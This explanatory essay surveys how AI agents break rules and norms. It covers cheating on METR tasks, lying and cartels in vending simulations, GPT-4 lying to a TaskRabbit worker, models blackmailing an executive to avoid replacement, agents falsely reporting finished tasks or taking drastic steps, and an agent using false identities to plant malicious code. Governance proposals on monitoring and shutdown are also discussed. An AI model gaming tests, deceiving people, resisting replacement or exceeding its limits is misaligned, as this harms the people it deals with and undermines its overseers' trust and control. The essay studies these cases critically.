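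In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. This definition includes both hacks in Schneier's sense and plain rule-breaking. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

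| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows why the scoring has such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the model's success rate is 3 out of 10, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If METR leaves them out, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the horizon is 20 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

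Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend in AI that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its leading rivals.

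The result is good evidence that a model will exploit loopholes without being told to, but weaker evidence about why. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how often models cheat, so some attempts may come from uncertainty about what the task allowed. That doesn't explain concealment well, though, because a model that had merely misread its instructions would have nothing to conceal. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developers want).

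METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

### A year with a vending machine

While METR's tasks show how models treat a test, Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in simulated and real businesses, looks at how they treat other parties. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that its main goal is to maximise profits and that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

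This falls between Schneier's two cases. The instructions don't tell the model to deceive anyone, but they reward only money. Schneier imagined giving an AI the goal of "maximum profit legally". Even with that goal, a model would have to decide which bluffs in a negotiation are acceptable.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

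| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

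Some of the lies took several steps. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the reduced prices were roughly what its previous distributor had charged. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. The model had found a vulnerability in the broad sense, because a supplier who can't check a rival's prices has to take a customer's word for them.

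Schneier thought vague social norms would be hard for an AI to exploit. Haggling by email depends on such norms, so these results count against his view, though only in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* likewise cautions that the earlier results for Opus 5 do not prove how the model would behave in a live business.

The table also counts against a simple version of his main argument. If a goal of pure profit were enough to make an AI use every available trick, all five models should have behaved alike, and the most successful should have been among the worst behaved. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without telling a lie. Lying may still have raised the profits of models that were worse at running the business. The results can't rule this out, because Andon Labs compared different models rather than honest and dishonest versions of the same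 one. Still, the goal alone does not explain the conduct, so some of the difference must come from how developers built and trained the models.

It is also unclear whether people would behave much better. Buyers invent competing offers, and companies form cartels. A fair comparison would have people play the same game knowing that the suppliers and customers were not real, and many would probably bluff. But a business that used an agent instead of an employee would lose someone who might object to a bluff, or at least hesitate to put it in writing.

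### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Schneier's statement that an AI "doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating" was a fair description of the vacuum cleaner, but it does not fit Claude Fable 5, a model that Andon Labs tested in June 2026. According to the lab's report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model ruled out fixing prices with competitors as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization". In two other instances, it described a plan as technically collusion and went ahead.

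In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This may be partly because Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents and so had more chances to collude. Even after allowing for this, messages about coordination were more than twice as common from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 too was well aware of what it was doing when it fixed prices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

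The model correctly applied phrases about cartels to its own plan, which the vacuum's software could not do. This is evidence against a sceptic's reply that the model was only repeating phrases that often appear near the word "cartel". Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so a model can both recognise a norm and obey it. An agent cares about a norm, in the sense that matters here, if the norm changes what the agent does when it would gain from breaking it, whether or not the agent has feelings.

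Fable 5 might also have cared about the norm but decided that it didn't apply. It once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The customers were indeed not real, and people relax their standards in games too. But the excuse becomes dangerous when an agent wrongly believes it is in a simulation, or when its actions reach beyond the test, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The excuse is also hard to reconcile with Fable 5's own statement that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation.

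If an AI knows the norms but doesn't care about them, some of the obvious remedies won't work. Another sensor or a better reward can fix a vacuum cleaner that drives backwards, but telling a model that price-fixing is illegal won't help if it has just written that itself. A more capable model would probably recognise more norms, but it would also find more ways around them. Asking a model about ethics is also a poor test, because it can give the right answers and then behave differently when there is money to be made.

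Knowledge of norms lets a language model apply a short instruction, such as not to take advantage of other people's mistakes, to cases that nobody listed, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner protected only the facts that someone had listed. Developers still have to make the model give that instruction enough weight. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a new version can improve on one norm without improving on another, since the collusion stopped but the lying to suppliers continued. If developers have to train restraint one norm at a time, they will need a list of norms, much as the planner needed a list of facts.

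A model that knows which actions people object to has some of the information it needs to hide them. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. Such an agent would behave much like Schneier's sociopath, whom reputation and punishment restrain only while someone might be watching.

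For now, much of the misconduct is easy to see because models often write out their reasoning before they act. METR found this somewhat reassuring. It praised OpenAI for not training the model on its written reasoning, which would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions, and for monitoring how the model behaved inside the company. Like West Virginia University's road tests, that monitoring covers behaviour outside the official examination. But METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

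## How were the dangers of language-model agents described before their release?

By the time METR and Andon Labs ran their tests, companies were already selling agents built on language models. But in early 2023, most people knew these models only as chatbots, which answer questions. A chatbot can give terrible advice, but a person still has to act on it. Between 2023 and early 2025, several research groups tried to work out what would change once a model could act on its own output. They had few real agents to study, so they drew on older AI systems, accidents with ordinary software and laboratory tests.

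### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, did not try to draw a line between agents and other programs. They listed four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- Underspecification. The system can reach a goal although nobody has told it how.
- Directness of impact. Its actions affect the world without a person in between.
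- Goal-directedness. It behaves as if it is aiming at some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning. Its decisions depend on one another and look far ahead.

Chan and colleagues gave the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the review. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given a subject, so the person never decides which papers matter. Chan and colleagues did not count a factory robot as an agent, even though it may run for a long time without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making.

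Chan and colleagues used the word "agency" deliberately, to oppose the view that designers control whatever their programs do. Arthur Samuel had held a version of this view in 1960. Chan and colleagues thought an agent could cause harm even without a bug, because its designers had not specified how it should do its task. They also insisted that people remain responsible for the harm.

Two years later, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI platform Hugging Face (2025) turned the idea of degrees into a five-level scale, based on how much of a program's behaviour the model decides.

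| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which tools exist, and when the program uses one |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
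| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Only the original request |

### Harm without a rebellion

Many of the harms that worried Chan and colleagues are slow and undramatic. For example, some social media companies train their recommendation systems to keep people engaged over long periods. Such a system can raise its score by learning what people like or by changing their preferences. No single recommendation does much damage, so the harm is hard to notice. The evidence came from existing software, including a rent-setting program that may have helped push up housing costs across the United States.

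They also feared that people would gradually lose the ability to govern themselves. A company or government office might hand one decision to an agent because the agent is cheaper, and others might do the same. Each would judge only the small risk of its own choice, and nobody would have decided to hand over all the decisions together. They also warned that power could shift towards the companies that build the agents. Among other measures, they proposed audits, simulations before release, limits on computing power, and a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as energy and health care.

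The lawyer and computer scientist Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard University, was more concerned about agents that nobody supervises. He published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic* in 2024 and discussed it that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). His best example, which did not involve AI, was a used book that appeared on Amazon around 2010 for about $2.4 million. Only two sellers offered it, and their prices rose every day. One seller seemed to be setting its price 1 per cent below the other's, while the other set its price about 30 per cent above the first's, perhaps planning to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered.

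Daily change: 1.30 × 0.99 = 1.287, or a rise of about 29 per cent

At this rate, a $20 book would cost more than $2 million after 46 days. Each seller's pricing rule makes sense if the other seller's price doesn't change. Zittrain argued that people design and train automatic systems as if no others existed, then release them into a world full of others.

He also described agents that keep running after their owners lose interest. Someone with a grudge might pay $500 for a bot to make a certain person miserable wherever they appear online. The owner could pay for the computing in advance and forget about the bot, which would carry on. Wiener worried that people would notice a problem too late. Here the victim would notice at once, but the only person who knows how to stop the bot would no longer be paying attention.

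Zittrain proposed that agents should stop after a set number of steps until a person restarts them. He took the idea from the internet, where computers discard a lost packet of data after it has been passed along a set number of times. He also proposed that agents carry labels, like car licence plates, so that the authorities could trace their owners. To encourage this, the law could cap the liability of people who labelled their agents.

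A step limit would stop the forgotten bot but not an agent that does its damage quickly, as the gym agent did. Someone who wants to harass a stranger also has little reason to label their agent. Zittrain answered that businesses could treat unlabelled agents with suspicion. This would work best for a pizza shop that can refuse an order, and less well for a victim who receives abusive messages from hundreds of accounts.

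### How people might lose control for good

In the best-known warning of the period, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. They had circulated a first version in October 2023. The 25 authors included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

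The argument begins with an AI system that has the wrong goal. Someone might give it a harmful goal on purpose. Well-meaning developers might also do so by accident, because their training rewards are imprecise or because the system later operates in situations unlike any in its training. People could correct the system if they noticed in time and it could not stop them. But a system good at hacking and persuasion could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to computers around the world. It might also plant security flaws in software it writes for others and exploit them later.

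Many of the predicted dangers depended on abilities that AI systems did not yet have. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that some of the failures they described had appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments. As evidence that abilities were growing, they cited GPT-4, OpenAI's latest language model at the time, which other people had quickly adapted to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. They also pointed out that computer worms had long been able to spread and avoid detection. The Morris worm supports the claim that copies of a program are hard to track down, but it followed fixed instructions, so it is weak evidence about a program that can plan against the people pursuing it.

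They also described a second route to the same outcome, in which people hand over control without AI systems having to scheme for it. If agents become cheaper and faster than workers, a company that checks every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. This is close to the gradual handover that Chan and colleagues described, and David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj co-wrote both papers. This route requires fewer assumptions about AI systems' goals, but it makes the word "irreversible" harder to justify, since people who gave an agent a job could in principle take it back, though doing so might be very expensive if no one remembered how to do the work.

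Chan and colleagues had a little more evidence for the first route. An AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. In another study, more training by trial and reward made a language model more likely to say it wanted wealth or did not want its operator to shut it off. Chan and colleagues warned against making too much of this result, because saying you want something is different from trying to get it. The two best-known tests of the period gave models a chance to pursue such goals.

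### A lie to a hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and testing. One of the testers was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources, make copies of itself and avoid being shut down.

During one task, GPT-4 needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. ARC had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

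Retellings often left out that a researcher operated the web browser for GPT-4 and gave it hints. ARC did not measure how often the model would lie, so the story is a single example. ARC mainly wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and it concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at this.

The lie is still informative because nobody had told GPT-4 to deceive the worker. The worker's question was a small social check of the kind people often use on one another, and GPT-4 could have answered it honestly. Instead, it treated the question as an obstacle to its task. Nine days after releasing the model, OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services.

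### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, was a much larger test that gave sixteen models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main version, the system prompt gave the model the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The model then read in the company's emails that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and that he planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal.

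Most of the models blackmailed him in at least some runs. The rates were highest for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 96 per cent each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta reached 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 79 per cent. When the researchers varied the story, blackmail almost disappeared if the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over its goal, but either one alone could cause it in some models. Explicit instructions not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

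Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had put both the threat and the means of blackmail in a short set of emails, and had closed off most of the less harmful ways for the model to avoid being replaced. A model trained on a lot of fiction might recognise a plot and continue it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research more generally for relying on anecdotes and often lacking proper control conditions. Anthropic accepted that the set-up was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

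These objections are a good reason not to read the 96 per cent rate as a forecast. They don't explain as well why the rate fell so far when the researchers removed the threat but left the compromising emails in place. The idea that the models were only playing along also fits poorly with Claude Opus 4's behaviour. What a model writes about its beliefs may be unreliable, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

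Anthropic has reported that its later models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards, do not blackmail anyone in this test. This suggests training can remove the behaviour, at least in a scenario developers know about. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over to other situations, because newer models are also better at recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

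People learned what GPT-4 and the blackmailing models were doing mainly by reading the reasons the models had written down. OpenAI had already examined several methods of supervision in 2023, including this one and its drawbacks.

### Seven practices and their problems

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper begins with a hypothetical accident in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented the accident, so each can blame the others. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let an agent buy things, and the airline could have asked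 for a person's consent.

Shavit and colleagues wanted everyone involved to agree on a minimum standard of care. They proposed seven practices and were unusually frank about what might go wrong with each.

| Practice | A difficulty they raised |
|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Rare errors add up over a long series of actions |
| Require approval for important actions, and forbid some entirely | People who approve many actions stop thinking about each one |
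| Give the agent cautious defaults, such as not spending the user's money | An agent that keeps asking questions is tiresome and collects private information |
| Show the user the agent's reasoning and actions | The written reasoning may not be what produced the action, and may be too long to read |
| Use a second AI to monitor the first | Monitoring costs money, and the same malicious text might fool both |
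| Make each agent traceable to a person | Criminals have strong reasons to fake an identity |
| Make sure someone can always switch the agent off | Stopping halfway through a task can cause trouble of its own |

An agent can do very well in a test of single steps and still fail most long jobs. Suppose that it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

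Shavit and colleagues pointed out that forbidding an action may not prevent it, because an agent could send an email, which its operator allows, to persuade someone else to do what the operator has forbidden. They also doubted that existing sandboxes could hold a very capable agent. They suggested preparing a fallback in case someone switches an agent off partway through a task. If it has sent two of five meeting invitations, for example, a script could tell those two people that the meeting may not happen.

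They described two ways in which people might become unable to switch an agent off. The agent might copy itself to computers its operator cannot reach, or people might come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be like shutting down the electric grid. They said their practices were insufficient for the risks of existing AI systems, "let alone" catastrophic ones, so most of their examples concern ordinary accidents. They also expected competition to push companies into using agents before the agents were reliable.

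Early warnings also described the danger of many agents failing together. Suppose a bank's loan chatbots handle 10,000 applications a day and fail on 1 per cent of them. The bank needs enough staff to process 100 applications a day. If a shared fault stops all the chatbots at once, the same staff must process 10,000. A manager would have trouble justifying paying for extra staff to cover a failure that has never happened.

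### Limits or better supervision?

Mitchell and colleagues thought supervision would not be enough at the highest level of autonomy, because people can set guardrails only around actions they anticipate, and an agent that writes its own code can keep creating new actions. Up to the fourth level, developers can still block an agent's contact with outsiders by leaving out the necessary tools. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, news and product descriptions, and judged how more autonomy would affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust. They found both benefits and risks at the lower levels, but no clear benefit from moving to full autonomy.

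Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is a strong argument for keeping people between a warning and a missile launch. It is less relevant to an agent that tidies files, whose mistakes do less harm and whose work may not be worth a person's time to check.

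Mitchell and colleagues defined "fully autonomous" in two ways, and their position also depends on which definition is used. Their scale applies the term to any system in which the model creates and runs new code. Elsewhere they added that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". Ordinary programming agents are fully autonomous by the first definition, which means developers have ignored the recommendation completely. A programming agent in a secure sandbox is acceptable under the second, so the argument depends on whether sandboxes work.

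A limit at the fifth level would also leave many harms possible. An agent that can only choose among existing tools could still have emptied the Meta executive's inbox, since email deletion is an ordinary tool. Preventing this would have required a different restriction, such as a mail program that deletes nothing until the user confirms. Shavit and colleagues had noted that the company deploying an agent can build limits into the surrounding software instead of relying on the model to follow them.

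Bengio and colleagues wanted both limits and supervision, but did not think companies should choose them alone. They called for governments to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy in important roles and halt development when dangerous abilities appeared. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. A test can reveal a dangerous ability but can also miss one, so regulators who had to prove danger would often be unable to act until after an accident.

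Bengio and colleagues made their requirements depend on a system's abilities. A weak system would need only a simple safety case, so people who disagreed about how quickly AI would improve could still support the same rules. This partly answers critics of strict rules who might object that the benefits of agents are also hard to prove in advance, and that a developer could never show that a general-purpose agent is safe in every situation. By 2025, Bengio was more pessimistic. MIT Technology Review's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* (2025) quotes him comparing the continued building of agents to "playing Russian roulette with humanity".

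Researchers disagreed less about ordinary harm and catastrophe than about limits. Chan and colleagues addressed researchers who study discrimination and abuses of power, some of whom thought that talk of powerful machines distracted from the people responsible. Bengio and colleagues wrote that dealing with both present and emerging harms was vital. But the two concerns compete for money and attention, and they can call for different remedies. An audit may show that an agent treats tenants unfairly, but it probably would not show what the agent would do if it could copy itself.

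Legal scholars asked who is responsible for an agent's actions. Hadfield (2024) stated the concern in her title, *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended studying how existing law would need to change and improving how agents' capabilities are measured.

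### What developers did next

Most of these warnings came after the first experimental agents but before agents were widely used. The first version of Chan and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2023. The version they presented that June also mentioned ChatGPT's plug-ins and AutoGPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to carry out a task.

| Date | Warning or test | Agent or tool released |
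|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Chan and colleagues, first version | |
| March 2023 | ARC's test of GPT-4 | ChatGPT plug-ins and AutoGPT |
| October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, first version | |
| December 2023 | Shavit and colleagues | |
| July 2024 | Zittrain's article | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic's computer use, in a test version |
| December 2024 | | Devin, a programming agent, on general sale |
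| January 2025 | | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| February 2025 | Mitchell and colleagues | Claude Code, a programming agent, in preview |
| June 2025 | Anthropic's blackmail report | |
| July 2025 | | ChatGPT agent |

Chan and colleagues had said they were not claiming that systems much more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon, but within two years companies were selling such systems. Scientific American reported that developers, under pressure to show returns on investments of many billions of dollars, were promoting agents as the next wave of consumer technology. Chan, Bengio and Shavit had all predicted this kind of commercial pressure.

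Developers mostly adopted the recommendations they could carry out themselves without slowing down much. Operator asked users to confirm important actions such as purchases, and OpenAI ran a separate monitor to look for malicious instructions on web pages. Both follow practices in Shavit and colleagues' paper. Bengio and colleagues had also asked companies for "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI (2023) published a test version of its Preparedness Framework that December, with processes for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes further progress, though this is the company's own account.

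Outsiders had trouble checking such accounts. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agents based on public information and correspondence with developers, found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks. Developers may have taken precautions they did not publish, but outsiders could not scrutinise those, and Bengio and colleagues had asked for independent scrutiny of companies' commitments.

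The more demanding proposals had less success. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling highly capable AI, but it disbanded the team the following May. Developers kept building agents that write and run their own code, and Zittrain's proposed limit on steps did not become a common standard.

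There was no general way to undo an agent's actions either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed rollbacks, which would void or reverse those actions, and a system for reporting incidents. A rollback has to work in the system where the agent acted, so the agent's developer cannot provide it alone. Andrew's gym, for example, would have needed a rollback to give the stranger's place back.

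## Have agents broken social norms without being told to?

By 2026, some agents had their own email accounts and were writing to strangers, so researchers could check whether agents lacked the restraint a person would show in the same position.

An agent may break a norm for any of these reasons:

- It lacks the norm. Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, would delete an irreplaceable file unless someone had listed it for protection.
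- It misreads the situation. A guest who takes a stranger's lunch for a free buffet has nothing against property, but he is wrong about the facts.
- It overrides the norm. Claude Fable 5 did this in Andon Labs' simulation when it described a plan as collusion and went ahead.

An agent that can state the norm does not lack it in the way the planner did. If the agent has misread the situation, a clearer description should change its behavior. Hiding its actions is a sign that it overrode the norm, since an agent that had only misread the situation would have no reason to hide them.

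### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, February 2026) tested how agents deal with several people at once. The team, based mainly at Northeastern University, set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software that Andrew used. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine that ran day and night, an email account, memory files, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

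Twenty AI researchers from the laboratory and its collaborators then spent two weeks trying to "break" the agents, for instance by impersonating people or trying to make the agents waste resources. They found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper presents eleven case studies. Many of the failures involved things people rarely need to explain to one another.

| Subject | What agents did | What most people would have known |
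|---|---|---|
| Authority | Followed instructions from people who were not their operators, and could mistake an impostor for an operator | Whose instructions count, and that a displayed name proves little |
| Ownership | Disclosed sensitive information, and in one case damaged an operator's email set-up to protect another person's secret | That the information and the equipment belonged to someone else |
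| Proportion | Took drastic steps to solve small problems, and repeated tasks until they used up resources | When a remedy costs more than the problem |
| Reports of success | Reported finished tasks when the state of the machine showed otherwise | That one should check before claiming to have finished |

The paper's first case study combines several of these failures. Natalie Shapira asked an agent called Ash, whose operator was her colleague Chris Wendler, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, within limits, but then revealed that a secret existed. Shapira told it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing it to find another way. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the account and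 lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Ash did follow one norm by warning that the step was drastic and asking for confirmation before taking it. But it asked Shapira, who had no authority over the account, instead of Wendler, who did. This looks more like a mistake about who was in charge than the lack of a norm about asking permission.

Shapira and colleagues also described five failed attempts, in which agents refused to help forge an email, for example, or rejected manipulation, and some warned one another about suspicious requests. The agents kept to a boundary like the gym's by using a service in the ordinary way when they could have altered its data files directly. So they had a good deal of information about norms but applied it unevenly.

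The study is weak evidence that agents misbehave unprompted. In the secret-keeping case, a person did tell Ash to reset the account, although the request should not have come from her. When nobody was pushing them, the agents were surprisingly passive and usually asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act on their own. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent through channels like Discord. The researchers were looking for individual examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur.

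In one case that involved no attacker, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. A human assistant would not need a rule against this, but the cause may have been poor memory more than a poor grasp of social norms. The team first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and later limited it to unread mail.

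### A blog post about a volunteer

The same month, an agent outside any laboratory attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. He described what happened in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun had offered a change to the library's code, and he declined it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a post that accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculated that he felt threatened. It later posted an apology.

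The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the attack, but outsiders can't rule out that the operator dictated or encouraged the post. According to the operator, the file that set the agent's personality included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. Such instructions make an attack more likely after a refusal, even though they don't order the agent to attack a volunteer in public.

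The agent had some norms. Its post appealed to fairness, arguing that people should judge code by its quality and not by who wrote it. But it gave much less weight to the norms that usually protect a volunteer who turns down a contribution. People sometimes write angry posts after a rejection too, and justify them by appealing to fairness, but a person would have had to spend an evening on the research and writing, and might have calmed down before finishing.

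It is harder to tell whether the agent misread the situation or overrode a norm. If it took the refusal for unfair discrimination, public criticism could have seemed a legitimate response. The apology does not settle this, just as the gym agent's apology did not settle its case.

### False names in a security test

The best evidence that an agent may deceive strangers without being told to comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026. AISI gave agents a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times with seven models to compare a new network with an existing one. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

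They found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's intended scope. These took place in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

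The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but noted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. According to Scientific American, the institute called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

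The numbers in the table do not give a reliable rate. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, but the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and material that it left behind. If the first agent had behaved differently, there might have been fewer later cases.

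The test conditions further limit the finding. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The public cannot use the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. The instructions also did not forbid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

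None of these conditions included an instruction to invent people. An open connection explains how the agent could reach the maintainer, but not why it lied to them. The faulty prompts are a better explanation, since an agent with no permitted way to finish a task must either give up or break a limit. Yet AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Switching off the classifiers also does not undo the training meant to make a model behave well. AISI had assumed that models with such training did not need an explicit instruction to leave strangers alone.

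A human security tester may also send false messages, but only with the client's permission and usually to the client's own staff. A tester who wrote to an outsider under five names to plant malicious code would probably lose their job and might face charges. The maintainer had not agreed to take part, and the agent did not treat them accordingly.

### Did the agent take the maintainer for a real person?

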